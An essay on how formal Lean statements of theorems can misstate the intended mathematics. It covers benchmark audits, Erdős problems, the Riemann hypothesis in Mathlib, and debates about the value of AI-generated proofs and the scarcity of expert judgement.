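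Most theorems have no such shortcut, but turning a prose proof into a formal one now takes much less work than it used to. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), which concerns equations for electrically charged gases, Gemini Deep Think wrote the proof in prose, and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean under a mathematician's supervision. Lean's kernel did the final check.

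## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A kernel gets no information about the claim the author had in mind, so no improvement to the kernel would enable it to detect that a formal statement is the wrong one. A program can compare the statement with a second formal statement of the intended claim, but someone then has to judge whether the second one is right. Nagashima uses *verification* for showing that a statement follows from its assumptions, and *validation* for asking whether the statement captures what people wanted.

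A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same thing as the informal claim it stands for. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in such texts is harder than deciding whether a program stops. Their result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a person or an AI model translating most real theorems correctly.

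### How a statement goes wrong

Leaving out a hypothesis usually makes a theorem too strong. Fermat's Last Theorem is false without the condition that n is greater than 2, because 3² + 4² = 5². This kind of mistake wastes a generator's time but doesn't produce a false success.

Leaving out a condition on what the solver has to find is more dangerous. Erdős problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Neither a nor b may be too small compared with n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. For large n, a = b = n meets all these conditions, because it makes the two products equal. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of problems stated in Lean, attributes the fault to the original wording, which set no upper limit on a + b.

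A missing hypothesis can also be harmless. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of problems that developers use to test AI provers. One of their examples is a textbook exercise about linear maps whose Lean version omits the hypothesis that the space is finite-dimensional. The exercise is true without this hypothesis, though they call it essential, because the axiom of choice supplies the required subspace in infinite-dimensional spaces. A proof of the Lean version therefore proves the original too.

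Hypotheses that contradict each other make a theorem empty, as in this example:

```
theorem empty (n : ℕ) (h : n - 5 < 0) : n = 1000 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

Suppose a Lean theorem assumes that n − 5 < 0 for a natural number n and concludes that n = 1,000. Whoever wrote the hypothesis probably meant n < 5, which would make the theorem false. But Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean sets differences such as 2 − 3 to 0. No n satisfies n − 5 < 0, so any conclusion follows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a less obvious case in a collection of combinatorics problems. One hypothesis said that a sequence had no period shorter than N, but the formal definition of a period was so loose that the hypothesis was always false.

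Lean gives subtraction and several other operations a *default value* where mathematicians would leave the result undefined. For example, it sets 1/0 and the real square root of −1 to 0. Every Lean function has to return something for every input, and default values save users from proving that b isn't 0 whenever they write a/b. The convention doesn't cause contradictions, because rules such as (a/b) × b = a still require b ≠ 0. But it can make a question trivial, such as whether any real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, because in Lean x = 0 does.

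A definition can also differ from the usual one. Formal Conjectures once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose i-th coefficient is odd for every natural number i. Lean gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, almost all of them 0, so no polynomial met this definition. The collection's definition of polynomial growth for groups mistakenly included n = 0. It required the number of elements within n steps of the identity to be at most C × nᵈ for every natural number n. At n = 0 there is one such element, but C × 0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0, so only finite groups qualified.

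Sometimes the user misunderstands a sound library definition. One Erdős problem is about dividing a group into non-overlapping pieces, and its Lean version used Mathlib's `Partition`. For subgroups, that definition requires the pieces to *generate* the whole group, which is a weaker condition than covering it.

Notation can mislead too. These two lines differ only in the position of a bracket:

```
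wrong:  atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)
right:  atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤
```

The correct line means that the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite, so the ratio gets arbitrarily large. The wrong line means that f(n)/n itself is infinite for infinitely many n, which is impossible because each ratio is an ordinary number. Lean accepts both lines because its upper limits also apply to sequences of true and false statements.

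Even a correct statement can look like a different one on screen. Freek Wiedijk named this problem after Pollack, who had warned about software that displays the wrong formula. A proof assistant is *Pollack-inconsistent* if it can display a theorem as text that becomes a false statement when entered again. With its usual settings, Lean displays the theorem that 1/2 × 2 = 1 for fractions as `1 / 2 * 2 = 1`. If someone enters that text, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and rounds 1/2 down to 0, which makes the equation false. Wiedijk proposed that the software read its own output back in and add detail if it gets a different formula.

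By autumn 2026, contributors to Formal Conjectures had corrected 291 misstatements:

| Source of the fault | Corrections |
|---|---|
| The translation changed the claim, for instance by omitting a hypothesis or using the wrong quantifier | 140 |
| The translator overlooked how Lean represents something, such as 0 being a natural number | 103 |
| The original relied on an unstated convention, for instance that the question is only about large numbers | 23 |
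| The claim changed as people repeated it in the literature | 15 |
| The translator misjudged how Lean reads a piece of notation | 9 |
| The original contained a mathematical error (problem 728) | 1 |

The first two rows and the row on notation cover translation errors, which account for 252 of the 291 corrections (87%). In the other 39 cases, a perfectly literal translation would still have been wrong.

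### The Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib

Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis like this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s".
- `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` assumes that the zeta function is zero at s. The underscore stands for a name that the definition never needs.
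- `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` assumes that s is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number. Since ℕ begins with 0, the formula has to use n + 1 to start at −2.
- `(_ : s ≠ 1)` assumes that s is not 1.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is one half. The real part is a real number, so here Lean reads `1 / 2` as 0.5 and doesn't round it down.

The zeta function is known to be zero at the negative even numbers. These are the *trivial zeros*, and the hypothesis does not concern them. Without the third clause, s = −2 would be a counterexample, and the formal statement would be easy to disprove.

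The point s = 1 causes a different problem. For s with real part above 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which grows without limit as s approaches 1. Mathematicians say that the function has a *pole* at s = 1 and leave it undefined there, but in Lean it must have a value.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recount that Loeffler's first announced version of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude s = 1. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that nobody knew which value Lean assigned to zeta there. If it had been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false, because s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1 instead of 1/2.

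Nobody chose the value at s = 1 deliberately. Mathlib builds the zeta function in several steps, one of which uses 1/(1 − s), and at s = 1 Lean evaluates this as 1/0 = 0. Loeffler and Stoll worked out that the final value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, and they proved in Lean that it isn't 0. The first version, which lacked the clause `s ≠ 1`, was therefore equivalent to the present one, but only by luck. With the clause, readers can check the statement without knowing how Mathlib defines the zeta function at 1.

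A reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Its construction in Mathlib takes thousands of lines, but the reader can skip it and rely on two theorems. One shows that `riemannZeta` equals the sum when the real part of s is above 1, and the other that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result of complex analysis, only one function has both properties.

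### How often formal statements are wrong

Error rates vary widely, partly because auditors count different things:

| Statements | How people looked for faults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 488 competition problems | Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared them with the originals | Discrepancies in more than half |
| Formal Conjectures, a sample of 100 | Manual and AI-assisted checks, plus later corrections | At least 14 unfaithful |
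| PutnamBench, 672 problems | Logical Intelligence corrected statements while solving them | 28 changed (4%) |
| FormalMath, 5,560 problems | Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers | 141 faults with a formal proof, in at most 2.5% of the statements |
| Proved statements in an audit that Chen and colleagues cite | Comparison with the original claims | About 57% unfaithful |

The miniF2F count includes simplifications as well as errors. The FormalMath figure is a minimum, because a program can certify that a theorem is false or empty but not that it differs from what was meant. The last row covers only statements that someone had proved. Statements made easier by mistake are more likely to be proved, so the error rate in this row will usually be higher than in the whole collection.

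Whether an error makes a statement easier or harder to prove often matters more than how common errors are. Of the 14 unfaithful statements in the Formal Conjectures sample, seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended, so only those three could have produced a false success. The sample included many simple statements that test definitions, so the error rate for open research problems may differ.

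Unprovable statements make proof generators look worse than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 problems with certified faults, all unprovable as written, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, ProofNet, strengthening statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of error can give a plausible overall score because their effects offset each other.

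### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean community whether this was a big deal. Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct before everyone got excited.

The problem concerns lists of whole numbers, each at least 3. After subtracting 1 from each number, the reciprocals of the results must add up to at least 1. The list 3, 4, 7 qualifies, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7, and whether the same holds for every other qualifying list.

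If 1 counts as a power of each number, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. The powers in increasing order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By this criterion, if the first term is 1 and no later term exceeds the sum of all the terms before it by more than 1, every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the sequence.

This condition always holds. For each d in the list, the powers of d smaller than the next term x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The reciprocals 1/(d − 1) total at least 1, so the sum over the whole list is at least x − 1. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier terms. If the solver may not use 1, which is probably what Erdős intended, the sequence for this list starts with 3 and the argument fails at the first term.

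According to Terence Tao, Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, which made it easy, and nobody noticed this until Aristotle found the proof within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, considered his formal statement faithful to the conjecture on the Erdős problems website, and even slightly stronger.

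The main fault in this case was in the English statement. Aristotle proved a true theorem that matched the published wording but was weaker than the open problem, and a perfect translation into Lean would not have prevented this. The Formal Conjectures version did at first contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization that the AI exploited, which is misleading if it suggests that the mistake was in the Lean code.

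### Testing a statement

An evaluator can test a formal statement in several ways before relying on it.

One way to check a definition is to *prove known consequences*, since the standard facts about it should be provable if it is right. Formal Conjectures has 2,144 small theorems that test its definitions this way, more than a quarter of its 7,559 statements. Contributors also formalize solved special cases of open problems, because a disproof of a case known to be true points to a faulty definition. These tests can miss a fault in any case that nobody thought to include. The zeta function is unusual in that two theorems determine it completely.

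The evaluator can also *prove equivalence with a second formulation*, preferably one written by somebody else. In 2020, Gomes and Kontorovich stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean using a different series, which also converges when the real part of s is between 0 and 1. Loeffler and Stoll thought it would be interesting to prove the two versions equivalent but had not tried. As long as nobody can prove the hypothesis, a proof of equivalence has to connect the two formulations. Once a generator can prove both, it can prove them equivalent without comparing them, as in the primes example. The test also can't reveal a mistake in a definition that both versions use.

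Trying to *prove the negation* exposes statements that are accidentally false. Formal Conjectures regularly has AlphaProof and similar systems try to prove and disprove its statements, and most of their successes reveal misstatements. A person has to decide whether each success reveals a misstatement or a real answer. The test works best on faults that make a statement easy to settle. If a statement is too weak but still hard, both attempts will fail and the fault will stay hidden.

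The evaluator can show that a theorem's hypotheses don't contradict each other by exhibiting an object that satisfies them. The object should be typical, because a trivial one may satisfy hypotheses that exclude every interesting case. This isn't always possible. For example, a theorem about odd perfect numbers may be sensible, but nobody knows whether any exist.

The last test is to *read every definition* the statement depends on. It can catch any kind of fault, but it relies on the reader's knowledge and patience. *OEIS Open* considers the risk of misstatement fairly low for conjectures about integer sequences, which mostly need only whole numbers and elementary operations. A theorem about curved spaces depends on a long chain of definitions, and a reader who guesses their meaning from their names will miss cases like `Partition`.

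The faulty statements in this section show how the tests complement each other:

| Fault | A test that exposes it | A test that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis n − 5 < 0 | Looking for a number that satisfies it | Proving the negation, because the theorem is true as written |
| Polynomial growth only for finite groups | Proving that the integers have polynomial growth | Exhibiting a group that qualifies, because finite groups do |
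| The misplaced bracket in the upper limit | Proving the negation, which is easy | Exhibiting an object, because there is no hypothesis to satisfy |
| The Riemann hypothesis without `s ≠ 1` | Reading how Lean defines zeta at 1 | Proving the negation, because the default value happens not to be 0 |
| Erdős problem 124 | Reading all the papers in which Erdős stated it | Comparing the Lean code with the website |

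### Who writes the statement

As with a challenge file, it helps to write the formal statement before there is a proof. In 2026, people used statements already in Formal Conjectures to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. As a similar precaution, Alexeev wrote the final statement for Erdős problem 367 by hand, though he let Aristotle complete the Lean proof, according to FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

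OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, and it also used a statement from Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes. The official prize problem lists four alternatives, and the theorem covers the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid. A statement written in advance can still be wrong. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, independent reviewers had to check that this one matched the mathematical claim.

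A formalization can state the main theorem faithfully and still change other results in the paper. OpenAI described its Lean code as a formalization of the results in the paper, but Bastounis and colleagues found intermediate results that differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, because it uses a different infinite sum. This weaker lemma is enough for the Lean proof, but anyone who cites the stronger one can't rely on the Lean code to verify it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's version is wrong.

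In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow suggests concentrating first on well-known conjectures, since an average referee would struggle to confirm that an arbitrary lemma in a preprint matches its Lean version. Most formal statements never get as much attention as Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, which Elliot Glazer thinks people have thoroughly scrutinized by now.

### How much of this AI models can do

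AI models are well suited to four of the five tests because the kernel checks the proofs they produce: proofs of a known consequence, of an equivalence, of a negation, and that an object satisfies the hypotheses. The evaluator still has to choose which consequences and objects to test.

Reading a formal statement to check that it says what was meant is harder to delegate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI models 92 problems and asked them to check each for six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. Both models were best at noticing wrong definitions and missing conditions, and much worse at noticing when a translation had changed the meaning in other ways. The researchers chose problems that already had labels, so these rates may not hold for ordinary statements.

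About three false alarms for every real fault is acceptable when checking one important theorem, but in a collection of thousands, that many false alarms take a lot of work to sort through. Models can help reduce them. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had a model review the warnings from their automatic checkers on one collection, the number of warnings fell from 427 to 277 without losing any confirmed faults.

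Newer models may do better. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the Navier–Stokes lemma, and in just over three minutes it identified the extra derivative and pointed to the relevant lines of Lean. They had told it which lemma worried them, so this was easier than auditing the whole paper. They could also check its answer quickly by comparing two formulas. Formal Conjectures uses AI models to compare new statements with their sources, but still requires a person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review each one.

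## What a correct proof is worth: understanding, importance and acceptance

Lean's kernel would accept a proof that 482,917 + 306,144 = 789,061. The formal statement is faithful and the proof is correct. The theorem is probably new, since nobody has had a reason to write it down, but it has no mathematical value. After confirming that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem, an evaluator still has to ask whether the theorem is new, whether it matters, whether the proof explains anything or contains a method others can use, and who will take responsibility for it.

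A theorem can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Some of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems were correct but already in the literature. A new theorem may be about objects that nobody studies, and an important one may have a proof that nobody learns from. Who answers for a result matters most when something goes wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, but readers of an anonymous proof may have nobody to ask.

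All four answers came quickly for the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The problem, from 1946, is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. Most mathematicians expected this number to grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements in which it grows faster by a fixed power of n. According to Kallel and El Louadi, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof the same day, which they had checked themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. One of them, Will Sawin, later supplied an explicit constant. Another, Timothy Gowers, said he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

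### Does trust come from readers?

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that Pollack was answering, attacked attempts to prove computer programs correct. In the social process it describes, people read, doubt, simplify, teach, generalise and use a theorem, and a false one is likely to cause problems at some point. A formal proof about a program is long, mechanical and unreadable, so nobody does any of this with it.

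Pollack defended formal proof by replying that many people can recheck the same file, which is also a social process. The kernel also gets the scrutiny that the individual proof doesn't. People read its code, try to break it and write competing versions, and every proof it checks benefits from their work.

Another reply is that the social process only detects something that a checker can detect directly. This follows from what philosophers call the Standard View. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) describe this view in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* before arguing against it. They quote Jeremy Avigad, who holds that judging an ordinary proof correct amounts to judging that a formal derivation exists. Jody Azzouni, another defender, thinks this explains why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are right.

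The social process is also patchier than the 1979 paper's description suggests. Alper's course slides, *Mathematics and AI* (2025), quote Vladimir Voevodsky's remark that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles arguments known to be correct, is "hardly ever checked in detail". De Millo and his co-authors knew that readers were scarce. They cited Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and added that most are ignored.

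These replies work well for the validity of a proof, which the kernel checks more thoroughly than any referee. They don't help with the other things readers do, such as simplifying, teaching and generalising theorems, because running a checker accomplishes none of these.

### Thurston on what proofs are for

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians are trying to find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought this was because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true and couldn't learn that from the calculation. In his view,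 their reaction had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. He compared them to someone new to computers who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then realises they didn't want a list.

Thurston had also seen that proving theorems faster than others can absorb them can discourage people from entering a field. As a young man he solved many of the main problems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject because they thought he was leaving little to solve, although he thought plenty of interesting work remained. In his later work he put more effort into giving others the background they needed to join in.

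According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026), Terence Tao calls for more "proof digestion", which means streamlining a proof, explaining it and connecting it to past and future work. His practical test of whether someone understands a proof is whether they can give a talk about it and take questions. A listener can ask what happens without one of the hypotheses, which a speaker who has only memorised the steps will struggle to answer. But a good speaker can also explain a wrong proof convincingly, so the proof still has to be checked separately.

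*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) takes Thurston's view further, describing human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs as its residue. This goes too far for people who need the theorem, such as an engineer who relies on a proof that a program never crashes and has no use for the insight behind it.

### Is correctness the main value of a proof?

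Weatherall and Wolfson argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians. By "correct" they mean that someone could turn the proof into a formal one. Their argument that correctness is not sufficient is close to Thurston's. For a proof to be valuable, the theorem has to be interesting, meaning that mathematicians learn something from it that bears on their goals, and the proof should show why the theorem holds.

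Weatherall and Wolfson concede that any widely accepted proof could probably be formalised in some system, but they deny that any one system sets the standard. For example, Gerhard Gentzen had to use methods that go beyond the usual axioms of arithmetic to prove that those axioms are consistent. Weatherall and Wolfson also point out that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute about a new technique by formalising it.

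Some errors have led to good mathematics. In the work that founded algebraic topology, Henri Poincaré claimed that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if certain algebraic measurements of it match those of a sphere. He later found a counterexample and replaced the claim with a better one, the Poincaré conjecture. Work connected with that conjecture led to four Fields Medals, one of which the winner declined.

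These examples show that a failed proof can be very valuable, but not that correctness matters less than people think, because Poincaré's error became fruitful only after he noticed it. The observation about disputes may be going out of date. In 2020, Peter Scholze asked others to formalise his theorem with Dustin Clausen, partly because he wasn't sure of the proof, and translating a proof into Lean now takes far less effort.

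Weatherall and Wolfson doubt that AI models can contribute much by themselves. They say that even if a model's text looked exactly like a mathematician's, it would be "essentially sterile", and any contribution would come from the person who read it and had new ideas. But a textbook also contributes only through its readers. The mathematicians who digested the unit distance proof used it much as they would have used a colleague's, and Sawin built on it.

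### Can a proof nobody understands justify belief?

Some philosophers think that a machine-made proof gives a different kind of justification from an ordinary one. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem rests partly on experiment, because no mathematician could survey the whole proof and everyone had to trust that a computer had worked properly. Kenny Easwaran's idea of *transferability*, which Weatherall and Wolfson describe, leads to a similar worry. On his account, a proof should let readers come to know the theorem without relying on the author's word. Nobody can do this with the 13 million lines of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a reader can only run the checker and trust it.

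That difference is real, but it comes from the length of the proof. A short AI-written proof can be transferable, and a long formal proof isn't, even if people typed every line. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't read. When they do, they rely on the author and referees, whereas for a Lean theorem they rely on a kernel that they can run themselves.

Defenders of the Standard View hold that a formal derivation is enough to justify a claim, and for many uses this seems right. A later proof in Lean can apply a theorem even if nobody understands it. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that just knowing a theorem is true can help in proving others. At the Stanford meeting, the mathematician Michael Freedman was fascinated by the prospect of certified answers to problems that people care about but don't understand, and compared it to space aliens landing.

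In 1999, the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could correctly determine whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would doom mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs. The oracle would harm the field in this way, but it would still be wonderful for someone with a particular question.

### What becomes scarce when checking is cheap

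Kallel and El Louadi think that when proofs are easy to check, expert judgement becomes the bottleneck. They compare the unit distance result with one of the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture says that for certain groups, an algebra built from the group determines the group completely. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof. Within a day, someone published a critique claiming that the groups in the counterexample lacked a required property. An OpenAI mathematician disputed this, other commentators found an apparent error in the critique, and people began to question whether the critic's institution existed. Some participants asked language models who was right. The dispute was still unresolved when Kallel and El Louadi wrote their paper, four weeks after the release.

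Their explanation is a simple model. Let g be the cost of generating one certified result, and a the number of expert hours needed to judge what it means. A developer with budget B can produce B/g results, while a field with H expert hours to spare can judge H/a of them. So

share of results that experts can judge = (H ÷ a) ÷ (B ÷ g).

Suppose a developer spends $2 million a year producing results at $2,000 each, and experts have 1,000 hours a year to judge them, at 20 hours each. The developer produces 1,000 results and the experts judge 50, or 5%. If the cost per result falls to $200, the developer produces 10,000 and the share judged falls to 0.5%. Faster proof-checking kernels don't raise this share, because the experts' time limits how many results are judged.

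Kallel and El Louadi also measured OpenAI's August release. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the formal statements only 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The Connes statement is 223 lines long, and a qualified reader could get through it in an afternoon, but such a reader is hard to find. The statement files introduce 218 definitions of their own, 22 of them in the Connes file. Judging them takes someone who knows both this branch of algebra and Lean, and who is willing to spend days on another organisation's claim.

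They also expect that checking proofs with a kernel will remove an incidental check, since a referee who reads a proof line by line also notices whether the theorem makes sense. As the number of unread certified results grows, they expect a certificate to become weaker evidence that any person has judged the result.

The model is sound within its limits, but the two cases may support it only weakly. Both come from one company, and Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge choosing them because the records were unusually good. Five mathematicians could hardly have digested the unit distance proof on the day it was announced unless they had seen it earlier. The difference between the cases may therefore mainly show that OpenAI arranged for expert readers in May but not in August.

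The Connes dispute is also an odd example of a question that only a specialist could settle, because answering the objection mostly required knowing what a Lean proof covers. Kallel and El Louadi found that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. They think it is still open whether the lemmas used to establish the property apply to the groups in the construction, but the kernel checks this. If the definition is right and the kernel has no fault, the groups in the Lean proof have the property, even if the prose proof contains errors. Specialists would still have to judge the other definitions.

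The number of hours per result isn't fixed either. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, which would shorten the reading. AI models can help too, as GPT-6 Astra did when it found the extra derivative in the Navier–Stokes lemma. Kallel and El Louadi reply that a formal check can never establish what a statement means, so the chain of checks has to end in someone's unaided judgement. This is a good argument against replacing that judgement with a proof. It doesn't show that an AI model can't make the judgement, because a model that interprets a statement isn't giving a formal proof either. Whether people should trust the model depends on its error rate.

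Experts also don't have to judge every result. If most of Ulam's 200,000 theorems went unread without much harm, most of 10,000 machine-made ones can go unread too. The shortage is serious when people want to use a result and can't find anyone to judge it. The model doesn't estimate how often that happens.

### Tao against optimising for solved problems

Tao is concerned about what happens to mathematics even if every result is correct and someone has judged it. On 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, he gave a lecture at Caltech called "Math 2.0". According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, he said further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics.

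Terence Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide people exploring a coast but aren't the reason for the voyage. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution. If an AI model goes straight to the solution, nobody explores the alternatives, and the ideas they would have produced may never appear. In March, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he had listed some of these by-products: researchers build expertise, find new directions and document instructive dead ends.

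Tao also worries about the supply of problems. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he describes good open problems as a resource that people are now mining in a non-renewable way. He says even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas secret. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, reports that Tao is concerned that young mathematicians may lose years of work. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had already "solved entire research programmes", leaving young researchers little time to adapt.

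Tao suggests creating separate places for machine-made mathematics rather than asking mathematicians to give up AI. The Decoder reports that he compares AI with cars, which clogged streets built for people and horses until cities built roads for them. The separate places could include large challenges in which proof assistants verify the solutions, or libraries of rough proofs that people then improve.

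His warning is a prediction, and it is too early to measure the long-term harm. The warning is most convincing for training students, because a problem that would have taught a student a subject over three years loses much of its use once a solution is public, however good the solution is. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that even one very productive person can drive others away from a field. But a solution can also give people more to do, as one did for Sawin.

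Other mathematicians disagree about which effect will prevail. OKdiario's *Los matemáticos avisan* reports that Gowers foresees enormous progress that the community can't keep up with, leaving an archive of almost forgotten results. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a vast library of proofs and guides that would raise new questions and give people new things to understand. Avigad is also more optimistic, and thinks the successes of AI provers have obscured a broader vision of what AI can do for mathematics (*What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, 2026).

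### Measuring the structure of AI-written proofs

If expert judgement is scarce, automating some of it would help. Programs can already measure how a formal proof is built, which might indicate whether people can learn from it. Aryal did this for 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's mathematics library, which together contain about 36,000 theorems, and compared them with Mathlib, two human research projects, and three smaller collections of AI-written proofs.

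Aryal compares the kinds of steps that proofs use, stripping out the names so that every use of "a = b and b = c, so a = c" counts as the same kind. The mix of steps in OpenAI's collection was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of Mathlib. About a third of the distance came from automated tactics such as `omega`. Some of the rest may come from differences in subject matter, which this comparison doesn't control for.

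A more informative measure concerns intermediate claims, which logicians call *cuts*. Suppose a proof needs the same ten-step argument three times. Writing it out each time takes 30 steps. Proving it once as a named claim takes ten steps, plus four to name it and refer to it three times, so the claim saves 16 steps. In general, a claim with a proof of p steps that the author uses u times makes the whole proof shorter exactly when

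(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

A claim used only once always makes the proof slightly longer. Gentzen showed in the 1930s that one can remove every cut from a proof in standard logic, and Aryal's program calculates how long each Lean proof would be without cuts.

Aryal also looks for repeated arguments that the proof's author never named. Suppose a proof would have 100 steps without any named claims, the author's useful claims cut this to 80, and naming every repeated argument worth naming would cut it to 50. Aryal measures savings in bits, where one bit means halving the length. The author's claims saved log₂(100/80) ≈ 0.32 bits out of a possible log₂(100/50) = 1 bit, or 32%.

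| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are longer with their intermediate claims than without them | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Intermediate claims used exactly once | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| Share of the possible savings achieved, all proofs | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Share of the possible savings achieved, proofs without automated tactics | 86% | 82% | 55% |

OpenAI's proofs thus contain many claims that don't make the proof shorter, and they repeat arguments that a named claim would have shortened. Leaving out proofs that use automated tactics narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The human research projects are a small sample from only two efforts, but they matter because Mathlib's reviewers polish its proofs before accepting them. Aryal also had to compile everything with one version of Lean and Mathlib, which removed 67% of the theorems in one small AI-written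 collection.

He checked his program against known theorems about cuts. One theorem at first seemed to fail for more than half of the Mathlib proofs it applied to, which meant the program was wrong. He found and fixed the errors.

None of this measures understanding directly. A claim used only once, as most of Mathlib's are, can still help a reader by marking a stage in the argument. Aryal's program counts a repetition only if the two arguments are identical, so it misses the most useful kind of lemma, a general one that people apply to many different cases. Shorter proofs aren't always clearer either. The one-line `omega` proof that a ≤ b and b ≤ c give a ≤ c + 1 is much shorter than the version with two lemmas, but the reader learns nothing from it. Aryal says that his figures are not judgments of the theorems' worth.

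### Scoring novelty and interest

Programs can filter out some worthless theorems. If an automated tactic derives a statement from Mathlib in a second, as it would for the sum at the start of this section, the statement is probably trivial or a small variation on something known. Searching the literature for a known result is harder because the same idea can appear under different names. In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR invented mathematical definitions and scored them for interest. One of its definitions was of numbers divisible by the number of their divisors, such as 12, which has six. Colton called them refactorable numbers, but Curtis Cooper and Robert Kennedy had already studied them in 1990 as tau numbers.

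HR's score had picked out something mathematicians did find interesting, even though it wasn't new. Douglas Lenat's program AM had similar success in 1976. It scored each concept for interest and worked on the highest-scoring ones. Starting from simple ideas about sets, it arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. But Lenat had written the scoring rules with elementary mathematics in mind, and they became less useful as AM moved on to concepts of its own.

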